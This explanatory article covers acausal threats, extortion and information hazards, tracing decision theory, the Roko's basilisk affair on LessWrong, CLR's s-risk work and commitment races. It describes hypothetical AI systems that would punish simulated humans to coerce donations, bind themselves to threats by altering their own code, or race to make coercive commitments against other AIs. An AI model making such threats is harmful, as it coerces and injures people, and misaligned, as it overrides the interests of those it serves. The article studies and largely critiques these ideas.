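# Withholding research on acausal threats and extortion as an information hazard

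## Acausal threats and information hazards explained

An acausal threat works through its target's own reasoning about the threatener, without any communication between them. The idea comes from decision theory, the study of rational choice, and interests people who worry about what powerful AI systems might do to one another. Some groups that study acausal and more ordinary threats have withheld part of their work because they thought discussing it could do harm. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a London charity, is the most prominent of these groups in the public record. Critics have asked whether the danger is real, and whether secrecy has mainly kept weak arguments from people who could have refuted them.

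### Extortion with and without a message

*Factors of extortion scenarios*, an undated analysis of how threats work, gives an example in which Alice and Bob each own $10,000. Alice has a button that destroys all of Bob's money and costs her $500 to press, and she tells him that she will press it unless he sends her $1,000. If Bob pays, he has $9,000 and Alice has $11,000. If he refuses and she presses the button, he has nothing and she has $9,500. If he refuses and she doesn't press it, each still has $10,000.

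Extortion is a commitment by one party, Alice, to harm another, Bob, unless he complies, where carrying out the harm would also leave Alice worse off. The payoffs alone do not distinguish extortion from trade, since in both cases the two parties bargain to avoid an outcome that is worse for each of them. The difference depends on the default, which is roughly what Alice would have done if she had simply pursued her own interests. Trade leaves both sides better off than the default, while extortion threatens Bob with something worse than the default. Retaliation also hurts both sides, but it responds to a harmful act. These distinctions are blurry. For example, a law that punishes bystanders for not helping in an emergency fits the definition of extortion, but most people think it is a good law.

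The $500 matters a great deal because pressing the button gains Alice nothing once Bob has refused, so she has no obvious reason to do it. *Threats Without Binding Commitment* (Shavell and Spier, 2002) modelled a threatener who cannot bind herself in advance, and found that a threat extracts no money if it is costly to carry out. Alice needs some way to make her threat believable. She might have a reputation to keep up, or she might destroy a little of Bob's money first. AI systems may have better means than people do. *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, 2026), a plan for CLR's work on conflict between AI systems, gives the example of an AI that deploys subagents bound to instructions that others can audit.

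Prediction matters as much as commitment. If Alice is sure that Bob will refuse, she has no reason to threaten him, and if Bob is sure that she will press the button, he has a reason to pay. Nobody has shown that better prediction favours the target. If the two could read each other's source code, Alice might make no threat because she foresees that Bob would refuse. *Factors of extortion scenarios* treats it as equally plausible that Alice would verifiably commit herself, and that Bob would foresee this and pay.

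*Credible Threats* (2025), a game theory paper, uses "threat" primarily to mean a kind of message, but also records a second sense, a dangerous feature built into a situation. If Alice says nothing, but Bob can see the button and knows how she has treated other people, he can work out what will happen if he sends no money. He then has much the same reason to pay as he did when she sent a message. The two are still in causal contact, though, because Bob has seen the button and Alice will notice whether the money arrives.

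In an acausal threat, Alice and Bob can never observe or interact with each other. Bob concludes, by reasoning alone, that someone with Alice's aims probably exists and would harm something he cares about if people who think as he does refused her. Alice never learns what Bob does, so she uses a model of how such people reason to predict what they will do, and acts on that prediction.

An acausal threat by Alice against Bob works only if several conditions hold. Bob must know enough about Alice to tell what she wants and what she would do. Alice must be able to predict Bob, including his reasoning about her. The harm she would do must affect something he values. Her actions must also depend on her prediction of him, because if she would do the same thing whatever she expected of him, he has no reason to comply.

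### What the target's decision theory changes

Even if all that holds, Bob may ask why he should care about an agent he can't causally affect. Decision theorists disagree about the answer, and they debate it using cases that don't involve threats.

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes a prisoner's dilemma between psychological twins, two people who reason in exactly the same way. They sit in separate rooms, and each must cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000. If both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. Causal decision theory recommends the act with the best effects. Since neither twin can affect the other, and defecting brings an extra $1,000 whatever the other does, it recommends defection. Evidential decision theory recommends the act that would be the best news about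 the world. It recommends cooperation, because a twin who cooperates learns that the other has almost certainly done the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the causal theorist's reply that cooperating here is "auspicious but not efficacious", a sign of a good outcome that does nothing to bring it about.

Yudkowsky and Soares defend a third view, functional decision theory, one of a family often called logical decision theories. An agent who follows it treats her choice as the output of a fixed mathematical function and asks which output would have the best results wherever that function, or an accurate model of it, runs. The twins run the same function, so they cooperate. The theory also applies to prediction, as in Newcomb's problem. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has put $1,000,000 in a closed box if she expected the agent to take only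 that box, and nothing if she expected the agent to also take a second box, which holds $1,000. Under functional decision theory, the expected value of taking only the closed box is $990,000, and that of taking both is $11,000. A causal decision theorist takes both because her choice can't change what is already in the closed box.

Acausal reasoning means choosing partly on the basis that one's choice is correlated with, or predicted by, agents one cannot physically affect. Suppose Alice is such an agent and threatens to harm Bob unless he complies. Let *C* be what Bob loses by complying, *H* the size of the harm, *p* the probability of the harm if he refuses, and *q* its probability if he complies. Complying is worthwhile only when (*p* − *q*) × *H* is greater than *C*. A causal decision theorist must treat *p* and *q* as equal, because Bob's act cannot affect Alice. The left side is then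 zero, so the threat gives Bob no reason to comply. An evidential or functional decision theorist may let *p* and *q* differ, because Bob's choice is correlated with Alice's prediction of it.

They may differ in either direction, however, which accounts that present acausal reasoners as easy victims tend to miss. If Bob's way of thinking leads to refusal, an accurate threatener foresees this and has little reason to spend resources on a threat, so refusing makes the harm less likely. Yudkowsky and Soares say that functional decision theorists resist extortion in blackmail cases, and *Factors of extortion scenarios* likewise advises refusal for any acausal reasoner whose refusal would sufficiently lower the chance of being threatened. Some of these theories are also "updateless", meaning roughly that the agent follows the policy she would have chosen before seeing her evidence (*Characterising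 Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) gives a formal version). Such an agent might ignore any evidence that made a threat more credible. The difficulty, as with Alice and Bob's open source code, is that a threatener may commit herself first, and no general result establishes who wins.

Evidential decision theory has its own weakness, illustrated by a case called XOR blackmail. A homeowner has heard a rumour of termites that would cost her $1,000,000. A predictor known for honesty finds out whether the rumour is true, and sends a letter asking for $1,000 only if exactly one of two things holds: there are no termites and she will pay, or there are termites and she won't. Once the letter has come, paying is conclusive evidence that there are no termites, so the evidential theorist pays. Yudkowsky and Soares call this a mistake, because the payment has no effect on the termites.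 *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) describes the same problem for an AI that trades on the stock market, with a price of $100 million. Neither case is an acausal threat, because the sender writes to the victim, and neither is extortion in the strict sense, because the sender does no damage to the house or the firm. The cases show only that an agent who chooses by what her act would reveal can lose money to someone who arranges the evidence.

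The dispute between these theories is unresolved. Causal theorists reply that Newcomb's problem rewards irrational people. An essay from the blog Hands and Cities argues for accepting some "acausal control" over distant events but warns that the subject is strange and uncertain. For the study of threats, which theory is correct may matter less than which one a given target uses, because a threatener who wants compliance needs a target who would comply, whether or not the target's reasons are good.

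Simulation-based extortion uses simulated minds in one of two ways. In the first, the simulated minds are the victims, and the threatener threatens to create them and make them suffer unless the target complies. This can work only on a target who cares what happens to such minds. The second relies on the target's beliefs about herself. A predictor may model someone with a few notes or with a full computer simulation, and if a simulation could be conscious, the target may wonder whether she is the original or the copy. The threatener controls what happens to a copy. Even a causal decision theorist then has a reason to consider complying, because if she is the copy, her choice can cause what the threatener does next. Both forms assume that simulated minds can have experiences, and the second also requires the target to think there is a real chance that she is one.

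### Information hazards

Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defines an information hazard as a risk arising from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that could cause harm or help someone cause it. He classifies these hazards by how the information spreads and what kind of damage it does.

An idea hazard arises when a general idea is dangerous even without details. Bostrom's example is the idea of using a fission reaction to make a bomb, which may be all the guidance a capable developer needs. An attention hazard arises when drawing attention to an idea increases the risk of harm. Adversaries have to search among countless ways to do harm, so if a country's defence experts talk mainly about viral attacks, they may signal that viruses are worth a closer look. Further discussion of an idea can therefore be harmful even if the idea is already public. Bostrom adds that clumsy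 suppression often backfires, since an adversary who notices it may conclude that the idea is valuable.

Bostrom's typology also addresses extortion. A commitment hazard is the risk that learning something will weaken one's ability to commit to a course of action, and Bostrom introduces it with blackmail. Blackmail requires the target to believe that the blackmailer holds something damaging, so a target who is unaware of it cannot be blackmailed. Bostrom has in mind ordinary blackmail, in which a real blackmailer contacts the target. Extending the point to threateners who never make contact requires further argument.

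Bostrom's definition covers only the harm done by true information, so an argument for an acausal threat is an information hazard only if it is sound, or if it contains some truth that creates the danger. The best-known argument of this kind, which a user called Roko posted on the forum LessWrong in 2010, upset some readers. Distress can count as a harm under the definition, since *Types of information hazards*, a list of Bostrom's definitions, includes a "psychological reaction hazard" for information that makes its receiver unhappy. But an unsound argument that frightens people harms them in the way a false rumour does. False rumours are usually countered by refuting them publicly, so the remedy for such an argument may be to refute it publicly rather than withhold it.

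Bostrom describes a man who believes that everything in a certain scripture is literally true, but does not know that it commands the faithful to drink sea water. Telling him about the command would give him true information that harms him because of his false belief. Someone could similarly argue that a bad argument is an information hazard because it is true that the argument exists and that some people find it convincing. That seems a stretch, because nearly every frightening falsehood would then count as an information hazard, and the term would no longer pick out anything in particular.

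*What are information hazards?* (Convergence Analysis, 2020) warns against two other misuses of the term. People sometimes reserve it for information that hurts the person who learns it, although the more serious cases hurt others. They also treat a hazard as certain harm, when it is a risk that may never materialize. The explainer prefers "potential information hazard" when there is only a general sense that harm is possible, with no specific reason to expect it. An outsider who hears that a group has withheld a document usually cannot tell whether it is an information hazard or only a potential one. Calling it an information hazard also does not settle whether to publish it, because Bostrom catalogues harms without weighing them against the benefits of openness.

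### S-risks and the Center on Long-Term Risk

An s-risk is a risk of suffering on an astronomical scale. An older definition required suffering that vastly exceeds all the suffering on Earth so far. The edited preface to the Center on Long-Term Risk's late-2019 research agenda instead uses "cosmically significant" amounts, relative to the suffering one should expect in the future anyway. A commenter on the agenda pointed out that, under the older definition, an intergalactic civilisation that spent just 0.01% of its resources on simulations containing suffering would count as an s-risk.

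A reviewer for the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research, commented on the agenda that an AI indifferent to people might have a reason to get rid of them but would have little reason to make them suffer. He thought the most plausible exceptions were conflict and the carrying out of threats. An extortionist has a reason to threaten the harm its target most wants to avoid, and for some targets that is suffering.

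The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) is a charity, registered in England and Wales, that does research, makes grants and runs fellowships to reduce s-risks from advanced AI. According to its *Transparency* page, CLR dates from July 2013 and became independent of its Swiss parent, the Effective Altruism Foundation, at the end of 2021. It was called the Foundational Research Institute until March 2020 (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2020). Threats are central to its work because, according to its research agenda, strategic threats against altruistic values, made by powerful AI systems or by people using AI, may be among the largest sources of expected suffering.

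A group with that belief has reason both to study threats closely and to be careful about what it publishes. Whether its caution was right depends on whether public knowledge of acausal threats, or of extortion more generally, makes anyone more likely to suffer harm. It also depends on what CLR and others actually withheld, which is hard to establish because CLR has published a good deal and no public list of withheld acausal work is known. Finally, it depends on how the withholding affected the danger it was meant to reduce and the research itself.

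## Whether learning of a threat makes a person a target

A distant threatener has no leverage over someone who has never thought about it, so telling people about acausal threats might put them in danger. This is the most direct harm that publication could do, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, gave it as one of his reasons for deleting Roko's post in July 2010.

### Roko's argument

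Roko was criticising a plan for making advanced AI safe. Yudkowsky, who later co-wrote the paper on functional decision theory, had proposed that a superintelligent AI should carry out humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. The Singularity Institute, LessWrong's parent organisation, hoped to create such an AI. RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk* is a hostile history of the affair, but it preserves the central passage of the post. In science fiction, a basilisk is an image or idea that harms anyone who takes it in. Roko's argument runs as follows.

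1. People may one day build a superintelligent AI that acts on humanity's coherent extrapolated volition.
2. Such an AI would prevent a great many deaths. By its own values, it would be better if people had built it sooner and had done more in the meantime to reduce existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's survival.
3. The AI reasons acausally. It treats its own policy as something that people in its past could have predicted, and so as something that bears on what they did.
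4. Some people alive now know about existential risks and can predict, at least roughly, what the AI's policy would be.
5. If these people expected the AI to punish anyone who knew of the risks and gave less than all their disposable income to reducing them, they would give more.
6. By a utilitarian reckoning, the good that the extra money did would outweigh the suffering that the punishment caused.
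7. The AI may therefore adopt a policy of punishing people who knew and did not give enough.

The people concerned might be long dead by then, in which case the AI would punish simulated copies of them. This makes the argument a case of simulation-based extortion in which the simulated minds are the victims. According to RationalWiki's history, Roko did not use the other form, in which the reader wonders whether she is already the copy.

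Roko thought that readers who took the possibility seriously, and gave more to escape punishment, would make the AI even more inclined to punish them, presumably because they had shown that the threat could work. As a way to avoid punishment, he suggested buying a lottery ticket with a firm commitment to give the winnings to AI research. He thought this would count as compliance because, on one interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible result of a lottery happens in some branch of reality, so anyone who buys a ticket wins somewhere.

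His main conclusion was that nobody should build an AI of this kind. In the comments he proposed replacing coherent extrapolated volition with something that "can't use negative incentives" on people who reduce existential risk.

### What would give a threatener a motive

Yudkowsky replied that people must not think in detail about superintelligences that might blackmail them, because only sufficiently detailed thinking could give a superintelligence a motive to carry out the threat. He also described what he called an obvious equilibrium, a stable pattern in which people accept every beneficial acausal trade and ignore every acausal threat, but conceded that nobody had yet proved this formally.

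A short calculation makes the point about motive more precise. The inequality in the previous section took the target's side, while this one takes the threatener's and uses its letters afresh. Suppose that a threatener punishes everyone who knows of its demand and refuses. Let *p* be the probability that a target complies, *G* what the threatener gains from compliance, and *C* what it pays to carry out a punishment. On average the policy brings in *pG* − (1 − *p*)*C* for each target, which is positive only when

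*p* > *C* / (*G* + *C*).

With *G* = 10 and *C* = 1, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9%. If 20% of targets comply, the threatener gains 1.2 per target. If 5% comply, it loses 0.45. If nobody complies, it loses 1 on every punishment and gains nothing, so a firm policy of refusal removes the motive to threaten.

People who have never heard of the demand do not enter the sum, because punishing them could not have changed what they did. Publication adds them to the sum, and its effect depends on whether they comply or refuse. Suppose a post reaches 100 people who had never considered the matter. If 20 comply and 80 refuse, the value of the policy to the threatener rises from nothing to 200 − 80 = 120. If only 5 comply, the policy is worth 50 − 95 = −45, and the threatener still has no motive to adopt it. Publication can also lower the risk. If 20 people out of 100 were already complying, a refutation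 that persuaded 15 of those 20 to refuse would reduce the policy's value from 120 to −45.

Whether refusing protects a person depends on how precisely the threatener can predict people's responses. If it can predict each individual's response, it has no reason to threaten firm refusers, because it would gain nothing and could only lose by doing so. If it can predict only how readers behave as a group, a refuser might suffer because enough other readers comply. Even someone who intends to refuse could then have a reason to care what others read.

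The 9% figure depends on the values assumed for *G* and *C*. A powerful AI might need very few resources to carry out a punishment compared with what it stood to gain, and with *G* = 1,000 and *C* = 1 the threshold falls to about 0.1%. *Roko's basilisk may work on humans* (2026), a dissenting LessWrong post by a worried reader, doubts on similar grounds that the resources required would be enough to deter a threatener.

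But the inequality also overstates the benefit of punishing, because it assumes that no target would comply otherwise. Let *b* be the share of targets who would comply even if the threatener never punished anyone, for instance because they imagine that it would. Punishing then beats not punishing only when (*p* − *b*)*G* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*. If targets cannot tell a threatener that would punish them from one that would not, *b* equals *p* and the left side is zero, so punishing is a waste however small *C* is.

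### Why hearing of the argument is not enough

In 2014, Yudkowsky explained on Reddit why he objected to Roko's argument. Raemon, a LessWrong moderator, reprinted the statement in *Worrying less about acausal extortion* (2023), a post advising worried readers.

The first objection is that once the AI exists, punishing people for what they failed to do would use up resources without changing the past. An AI that followed causal decision theory would not do it, because it would gain nothing, just as Alice gained nothing by pressing her button once Bob had refused. Yudkowsky did not think this settled the matter, because he had proposed a rival to causal decision theory. Whatever allows an agent who follows this rival theory to keep a promise at a loss might also allow it to carry out a threat at a loss.

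His other objection, which concerns knowledge, is harder to get around. On his theory, two agents can cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma only if each knows certain things about the other, even when both are trying to cooperate. He wrote that nobody on Earth, himself included, had the knowledge needed to set themselves up as a target, even if they tried. A threatener facing people who lack that knowledge does best to let them believe in the threat and never carry it out, which means that *b* equals *p* in the terms used above.

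A commenter on Raemon's post asked why an AI could not reason that torture would slightly increase the chance of compliance. It could, but the increase would have to come from its actual disposition to punish, not just from people's fear that it has one. Someone who cannot inspect the AI will have the same fear whether or not it is disposed to punish.

Raemon adds that he would want a brain at least the size of a planet to model a superintelligence well enough to make a specific, conditional deal with it. The dissenting reader replies that a person needs to model only the part of the AI's reasoning that bears on the decision, and that this part may be simple. That is a fair answer to Raemon, since people can fear an ordinary blackmailer without knowing much about him. But it doesn't answer Yudkowsky, because someone who knows only a simple argument for punishing can't tell whether an AI would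 act on it or consider it and then do nothing.

The target must also know what the threatener wants. Another LessWrong user, Interstice, pointed out that humanity might create any of many AIs with competing aims, so complying with one could provoke another. *Roko's basilisk may work on humans* says that AIs capable of acausal reasoning could coordinate instead. Even if they could, nobody today can say what they would agree to demand, and a threatener gains little from a demand the target can't work out.

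Roko's own version has another problem: the AI making the threat is supposed to be friendly. RationalWiki's history quotes Yudkowsky as saying there is about zero probability that a friendly AI would torture people for not helping it exist. He wrote that if he had expected a design to do that, he would have built a different AI. This rules out Roko's scenario but not threats from an AI with other aims.

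None of these objections is a proof, but together they make it very unlikely that anyone became a target by reading Roko's post. Yudkowsky said there were further obstacles but would not describe them, in case the reasoning he had published had a flaw. Worried readers therefore had to take part of his reassurance on trust, and the dissenting reader wonders whether he really has further reasons or only wants to calm people down.

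### Critch's claim that no powerful hazard exists

Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, went further than Yudkowsky. In *Acausal normalcy* (2023), he reports that he has thought a good deal about acausal trade and proved some theorems about its feasibility. He believes there are no "powerful information hazards" about it that "stand up to clear and circumspect reasoning". He meant this as comfort, because several people had told him the topic had harmed the mental health of people they knew. He blames the harm on how others have framed the subject, which he thinks gives too much attention to the worst possible trades.

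Critch's argument begins with how distant civilisations could reach agreements at all. The usual stories have each of them simulate the other, which is simulating the first, and so on without end. Critch thinks that written proofs would be much cheaper, and he points to a result in logic called Payor's Lemma. Write □ for "it is provable that", and let *x* be the statement that both civilisations keep some agreement. The lemma starts from the condition

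□(□*x* → *x*) → *x*,

which means that *x* holds if one can prove that a proof of *x* would be enough to make it true. If this condition is itself provable, then so is *x*. To see why, start with the triviality that if *x* is true, then "□*x* → *x*" is true as well. Anyone with a proof of *x* could therefore also prove "□*x* → *x*", so □*x* implies □(□*x* → *x*). By the condition, that in turn implies *x*. Joining these steps gives a proof of "□*x* → *x*", and with that proof in hand the condition yields *x*. Two civilisations whose policies satisfied the condition could thus both keep the agreement without simulating anything.

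The lemma applies to any *x*, good or bad, so it can't rule out coercion by itself. But it requires policies that satisfy its condition. For example, *x* could be the statement that a target pays and the threatener spares her. If the target refuses to pay no matter what anyone can prove, her policy doesn't satisfy the condition. Here too, the outcome depends on whether targets are disposed to comply.

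Critch offers reassurance by arguing that deals between two parties matter less than norms that a great many civilisations could endorse. He expects these to resemble ordinary human norms, particularly those about respecting boundaries. A boundary is anything that separates one being or group from another, such as skin, a garden fence or a national border, and respecting it means getting consent before crossing it. Extortion would presumably violate such norms. But Critch chose not to argue at length that boundaries are special, and he strongly suspects that AI systems would not automatically discover and obey acausal norms.

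Wei Dai, the cryptographer who developed updateless decision theory, asked in a comment why civilisations would develop norms at all, when they might instead merge their values into a single goal. Critch replied that merging is risky, since one party might have exaggerated its preferences to exploit the other, and that any merger needs prior rules about boundaries. Dai also suggested that most participants in an acausal economy might be misaligned AIs that other civilisations had created by accident, which would make its customs even harder to predict. Another commenter doubted that proofs would replace simulations entirely, because beliefs about simulations can influence even agents who follow causal decision theory.

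The dissenting reader accepts that norms may exist among superintelligences but doubts that they would protect humans, who may be too simple to count as parties to them. The reader compares this to the way people treat animals. This is a reasonable doubt about Critch's positive picture, but it gives less reason to think that humans are good targets, because a being too simple to take part in acausal agreements may also be too simple to respond to acausal threats in any way a threatener could use.

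One commenter objected to Critch's decision to publish, asking whether he had consulted other researchers, whether they agreed that open discussion was beneficial, and whether he had considered the unilateralist's curse, in which the most optimistic of several people who can each act alone decides for all of them. The objection has some force, since Critch offers his own judgement that there is nothing dangerous to find, and someone who had missed a danger would offer the same judgement. His claim also covers only hazards that survive careful reasoning, whereas distress, the harm with the best evidence, can come from hasty or confused reasoning.

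### What the deletion and the ban did

According to RationalWiki's history, Yudkowsky deleted Roko's post and all the discussion of it within four hours. He claimed in a notice that the original version had done "actual psychological damage to at least some readers". He added that this would be reason enough to remove it even if everything in the discussion was false, "which is hopefully the case". He banned the topic from LessWrong, and the ban lasted about five years.

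Many outsiders took this to mean that Yudkowsky believed Roko's argument. He later gave a different account on Reddit, part of which appears in Bensinger's *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk*. He wrote that Roko thought he had found an idea that would lead future AIs to torture whoever had it, and had promptly posted it on the public internet. Yudkowsky was shocked, shouted at him and deleted the post, a reaction he later considered very foolish. He had never thought Roko was right about an AI that acts on coherent extrapolated volition, but he worried that some unknown variant of the idea might work, and he thought being exposed to it would benefit no one.

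This account doesn't fit the original outburst perfectly, because in 2010 Yudkowsky also wrote that Roko had potentially given superintelligences a stronger motive to do terrible things. But he added that he doubted whether anyone, himself included, knew enough detail to be in danger. That remark and the "hopefully" in the deletion notice suggest that he was unsure and thought the uncertainty was reason enough to delete the post.

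The argument that even a tiny chance of harm justified removing Roko's post is weak because it assumes that reading and openly discussing the post could do no good. Yudkowsky also deleted the replies, in which other members had promptly rejected Roko's argument. People who had already read the post lost those rebuttals, and if the danger depends on how many readers comply, rebuttals reduce it.

The ban also failed to keep the idea quiet. RationalWiki's history calls this an example of the Streisand effect, in which an attempt to hide something draws attention to it. Bostrom warned that clumsy suppression can do this. A LessWrong user coined the name "Roko's basilisk" in early 2011, and by late 2012 it was trending in Google searches. In 2014 the webcomic xkcd mentioned it and Slate magazine published an article about it. When Yudkowsky tried to explain himself on a Reddit forum for xkcd fans,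 the moderators removed his reply as antagonistic but later restored it, according to the LessWrong thread *Todays xkcd*.

The idea then spread well beyond people interested in decision theory. The Conversation's *Elon Musk, Grimes, and the philosophical thought experiment that brought them together* introduced it to a general audience and quoted Yudkowsky's tirade. *Explaining Roko's Basilisk* (2020) called it basically a meme for mocking LessWrong, but acknowledged that it was unclear how seriously anyone had taken it. It was still circulating in July 2026, when West Coast Stat Views' *I probably should have worked in a Matrix reference* repeated a retelling from Tom Chivers's book *The AI Does Not Hate You*.

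Suppression also led to an ordinary causal threat. A frustrated LessWrong member threatened to email right-wing bloggers each time a moderator censored a post, hoping to get harmful regulation passed and so make a global catastrophe very slightly more likely. According to RationalWiki's history, people on the site took this seriously, and Yudkowsky did not give in.

Bensinger's main complaint is that the ban kept LessWrong's members from correcting what others wrote about them. Slate described them as "freaked out" by the argument but paid little attention to how many of them, if any, believed it. Writers elsewhere presented Roko's post as an attempt to frighten people into donating to AI research, though Roko had argued that nobody should build the AI in question. Bensinger says they confused "if people build this AI, it will punish them" with "people should obey this AI". He found no example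 of anyone using the argument to raise money. A 2021 copy of RationalWiki's article still made this mistake in its opening, which likened the argument to a version of Pascal's wager in which people should support developing such an AI, though it explains further down that Roko was pointing out a flaw in Yudkowsky's proposal.

Roko's post ended by arguing against building the AI that would make the threat. In popular retellings, the lesson was instead to comply with the threat. On Yudkowsky's own theory of the danger, the retellings were the worse version to circulate, yet for several years the people best placed to explain why one should refuse could not do so on their own forum.

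Bensinger thinks the deletion made little sense however Yudkowsky judged the risk. If Yudkowsky thought someone might repair the argument, he should not have scolded Roko about it in public. If he thought nobody could, a continuing ban was a poor way to teach people to handle real information hazards carefully.

Withholding information does not necessarily backfire. A commenter on Bensinger's post observed that nobody hears about censorship that works, so the known cases are mostly failures. The commenter cited a technology forum on Reddit where an automatic filter removed every post about Tesla for over a year before anyone noticed. Yudkowsky, however, deleted something that people had already read, and drew attention to the deletion. The LessWrong case is therefore weak evidence about what happens when a group quietly decides not to publish a document.

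### Reports of distress

Reading about a threat can distress people even if the threat is not real. There is some evidence that this has happened, but it is thin, and retelling has distorted some of it. Roko wrote in his post that one person at the Singularity Institute, whom he did not name, had worried about the scenario enough to have nightmares. Yudkowsky mentioned damage to "at least some readers" in his notice but gave no details. According to RationalWiki's history, some people familiar with LessWrong's ideas suffered serious distress even when they were fairly sure that the problem was silly.

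After leaving the site and deleting his contributions, Roko returned briefly to write that he wished he had never learned of any of these ideas. He put the chance that they had exposed him to great harm at about 1 in 500.

Stories of nervous breakdowns are less well supported. A newspaper reported one breakdown as a rumour, and Wikipedia's article on LessWrong later attributed the claim to Yudkowsky. A former Wikipedia administrator checked the three sources cited there, found that none supported it, and concluded that the story was probably a garbled account of the nightmares. Nobody seems to have established how many readers were distressed or for how long. Members of LessWrong have maintained that only a few people there took the argument very seriously.

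The steadiest evidence comes from Raemon, who reported in 2023 that LessWrong's moderators heard about once a month from a new user worried about Roko's argument or something like it. That is a small number for a large website, though it counts only people who wrote in. These messages also show that distress continued long after the ban ended. Some of these users had probably heard of the idea because the ban made it famous, but Raemon does not discuss how they found it.

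Raemon noticed that explanations rarely helped. When someone told a new user why the threat doesn't work, the user would raise a special case the explanation hadn't covered. He suspects that many of these users are caught in an anxiety loop, in which each attempt to settle the question keeps the worry going. He therefore suggests finding something else to think about, getting sleep and exercise, talking it through with a friend for an agreed couple of hours, or seeing a therapist. He guesses that depression or anxiety that warrants medical attention plays a part in more than 30% of cases where the worry lasts over a month. He also says he knows roughly 100 people who take acausal trade seriously and live without fear of acausal threats.

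Publicly refuting a frightening but unsound argument may therefore keep many people from becoming worried without helping those who already are. Raemon had never seen anyone go from very worried to not worried, and he asked readers who had recovered to describe what worked.

His advice also has a logical weakness. He argues that if acausal threats are dangerous to think about, people should stop, and if they aren't, worrying is a waste of time. An anxious reader can take the first half as a warning that the damage is already done. One commenter, who had been thinking about such threats for about ten months, read several pages on the subject, including Raemon's, and concluded that the ideas really were dangerous to consider in detail. This person worried about having already done so, felt stuck, and found Critch's picture of civilisations reasoning about one another a bit scarier than the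 simulations it was supposed to replace. Another commenter pointed out that making "moving on" the goal is a way of not taking a question seriously. Doing so is often right, but it is not an argument that the threat is unreal.

Wei Dai raised a different objection to Raemon. He agreed that acausal extortion between humans and AIs probably doesn't work, but worried about what happens once advanced AI exists. Yudkowsky's argument from ignorance relies on how little a human can know about a superintelligence. Two AI systems might know a great deal about each other, and a human who asked one of them for help with these questions would be reasoning with more than a human's knowledge.

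## Whether knowledge of commitments makes conflict more likely

Two AI systems that know a great deal about each other could each try to commit to a hard line before the other does. Extortion depends on commitments that the target believes, so studying how commitments work might help AI systems or their developers make more effective threats. It might also help them avoid conflict. Much of the theory about commitments is public.

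### Commitment races

The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, argued that agents who choose entirely by the expected consequences of their actions have a strong incentive to commit as early as possible, and that commitments made too early can be disastrous. Such agents don't care whether someone's bad behaviour created the choice they face. He called them both bullies and cowards, because they threaten anyone who will probably give in without retaliating and give in to credible threats themselves. Concern for their reputation usually restrains them, since a child who hands over lunch money invites more bullying, but it may not when the stakes are high enough.

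The game of Chicken shows how the race works. Alice and Bob drive towards each other, and each can yield by swerving or stand firm by driving straight. In each cell, Alice's payoff comes first.

| | Bob yields | Bob stands firm |
|---|---|---|
| Alice yields | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Alice stands firm | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

Suppose Alice throws her steering wheel out of the window and Bob sees her do it. He now gets 1 if he yields and 0 if he doesn't, so he yields and Alice gets 4. If Bob had thrown his wheel out first, he would have got 4 and Alice 1. The first driver to commit credibly wins because the other must then choose between a bad outcome and a worse one.

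Bob would have been in a stronger position if he had been unable to see Alice's car and she had known it. Throwing out her wheel could not have influenced him, so she would have risked a crash for nothing. They would be back in the original game, where in the one symmetric equilibrium each stands firm half the time and gets 2 on average, which is better for Bob than 1. But once the wheel is gone, Bob is better off knowing it, because he can then avoid the crash. He is worse off because Alice expects him to see her commitment and respond to it.

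If both drivers throw out their steering wheels before either sees what the other has done, they crash and get 0 each. Each driver's choice would have won against an opponent who could still swerve.

"First" here refers to the order in which each agent learns about the others, not to clock time. Kokotajlo argued that an agent's choices at any moment give way to whatever commitments it has learned about so far. The race can therefore happen between agents who never meet, if each can work out how the other reasons. He thought updateless agents, who follow policies chosen before seeing their evidence, were a particularly important case. Becoming updateless is like making many commitments at once, and an agent who wants to do this before learning about its rivals must do it before thinking much about them.

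Commitments made in ignorance can clash even when both sides mean well. Kokotajlo imagined two AI systems that each resolve to punish bullies severely, but define bullying by different standards of a fair deal. One uses the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of its largest possible gain.

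The two standards can give quite different results. Suppose Bob can gain 10 as long as Alice takes no more than 5, and each further unit she takes reduces his gain by 2, so she can get at most 10. The Nash solution gives Alice 5 and Bob 10, while the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each of them about 6.7. If Bob is committed to the first and Alice to the second, each regards the other's demand as bullying, and neither can back down when they meet many years later.

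Kokotajlo argued that even intelligent systems might make such a foolish commitment. He reasoned that they would benefit collectively from learning more before committing, but that each benefits individually from committing sooner, so they may act before they are wise enough to see the mistake. Another objection is that costly threats are fairly rare among people today. He replied that an AI could bind itself by altering its own code, and that some AI systems might be hard to retaliate against and might not believe they were part of a population in which reputation matters. These are reasons to take the possibility seriously, but they do not show that it is likely. Kokotajlo presented his claims as weakly held and said he was not certain the problem was a big one.

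If this kind of analysis is published, readers might learn to commit early or to make their commitments conditional on what others commit to. Designers of AI systems might also learn how to build defences.

### Learning to commit early

Publication can teach someone to commit early only if they did not already know that doing so can help, and that idea is old. According to *Conditional strategy equilibrium* (2021), a paper on games with conditional commitments, the economist Thomas Schelling argued in 1956 that binding oneself irreversibly can serve as a threat and benefit the person who does it. A reader in 2019 could have learned from Kokotajlo how this applies to AI systems and to agents who never meet, but it was already known that commitment can win a game of Chicken.

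The lesson also becomes less useful as more people learn it. Suppose players who have never thought about commitments yield out of habit, and a share *q* of players commit in advance without being able to see whether their opponents have too. An early committer gets 4 against an uncommitted opponent and 0 against another committer, for an average of 4 − 4*q*. A player who waits gets 3 against an uncommitted opponent and 1 against a committer, for an average of 3 − 2*q*. Committing early therefore gives the higher average only while *q* is below one half.

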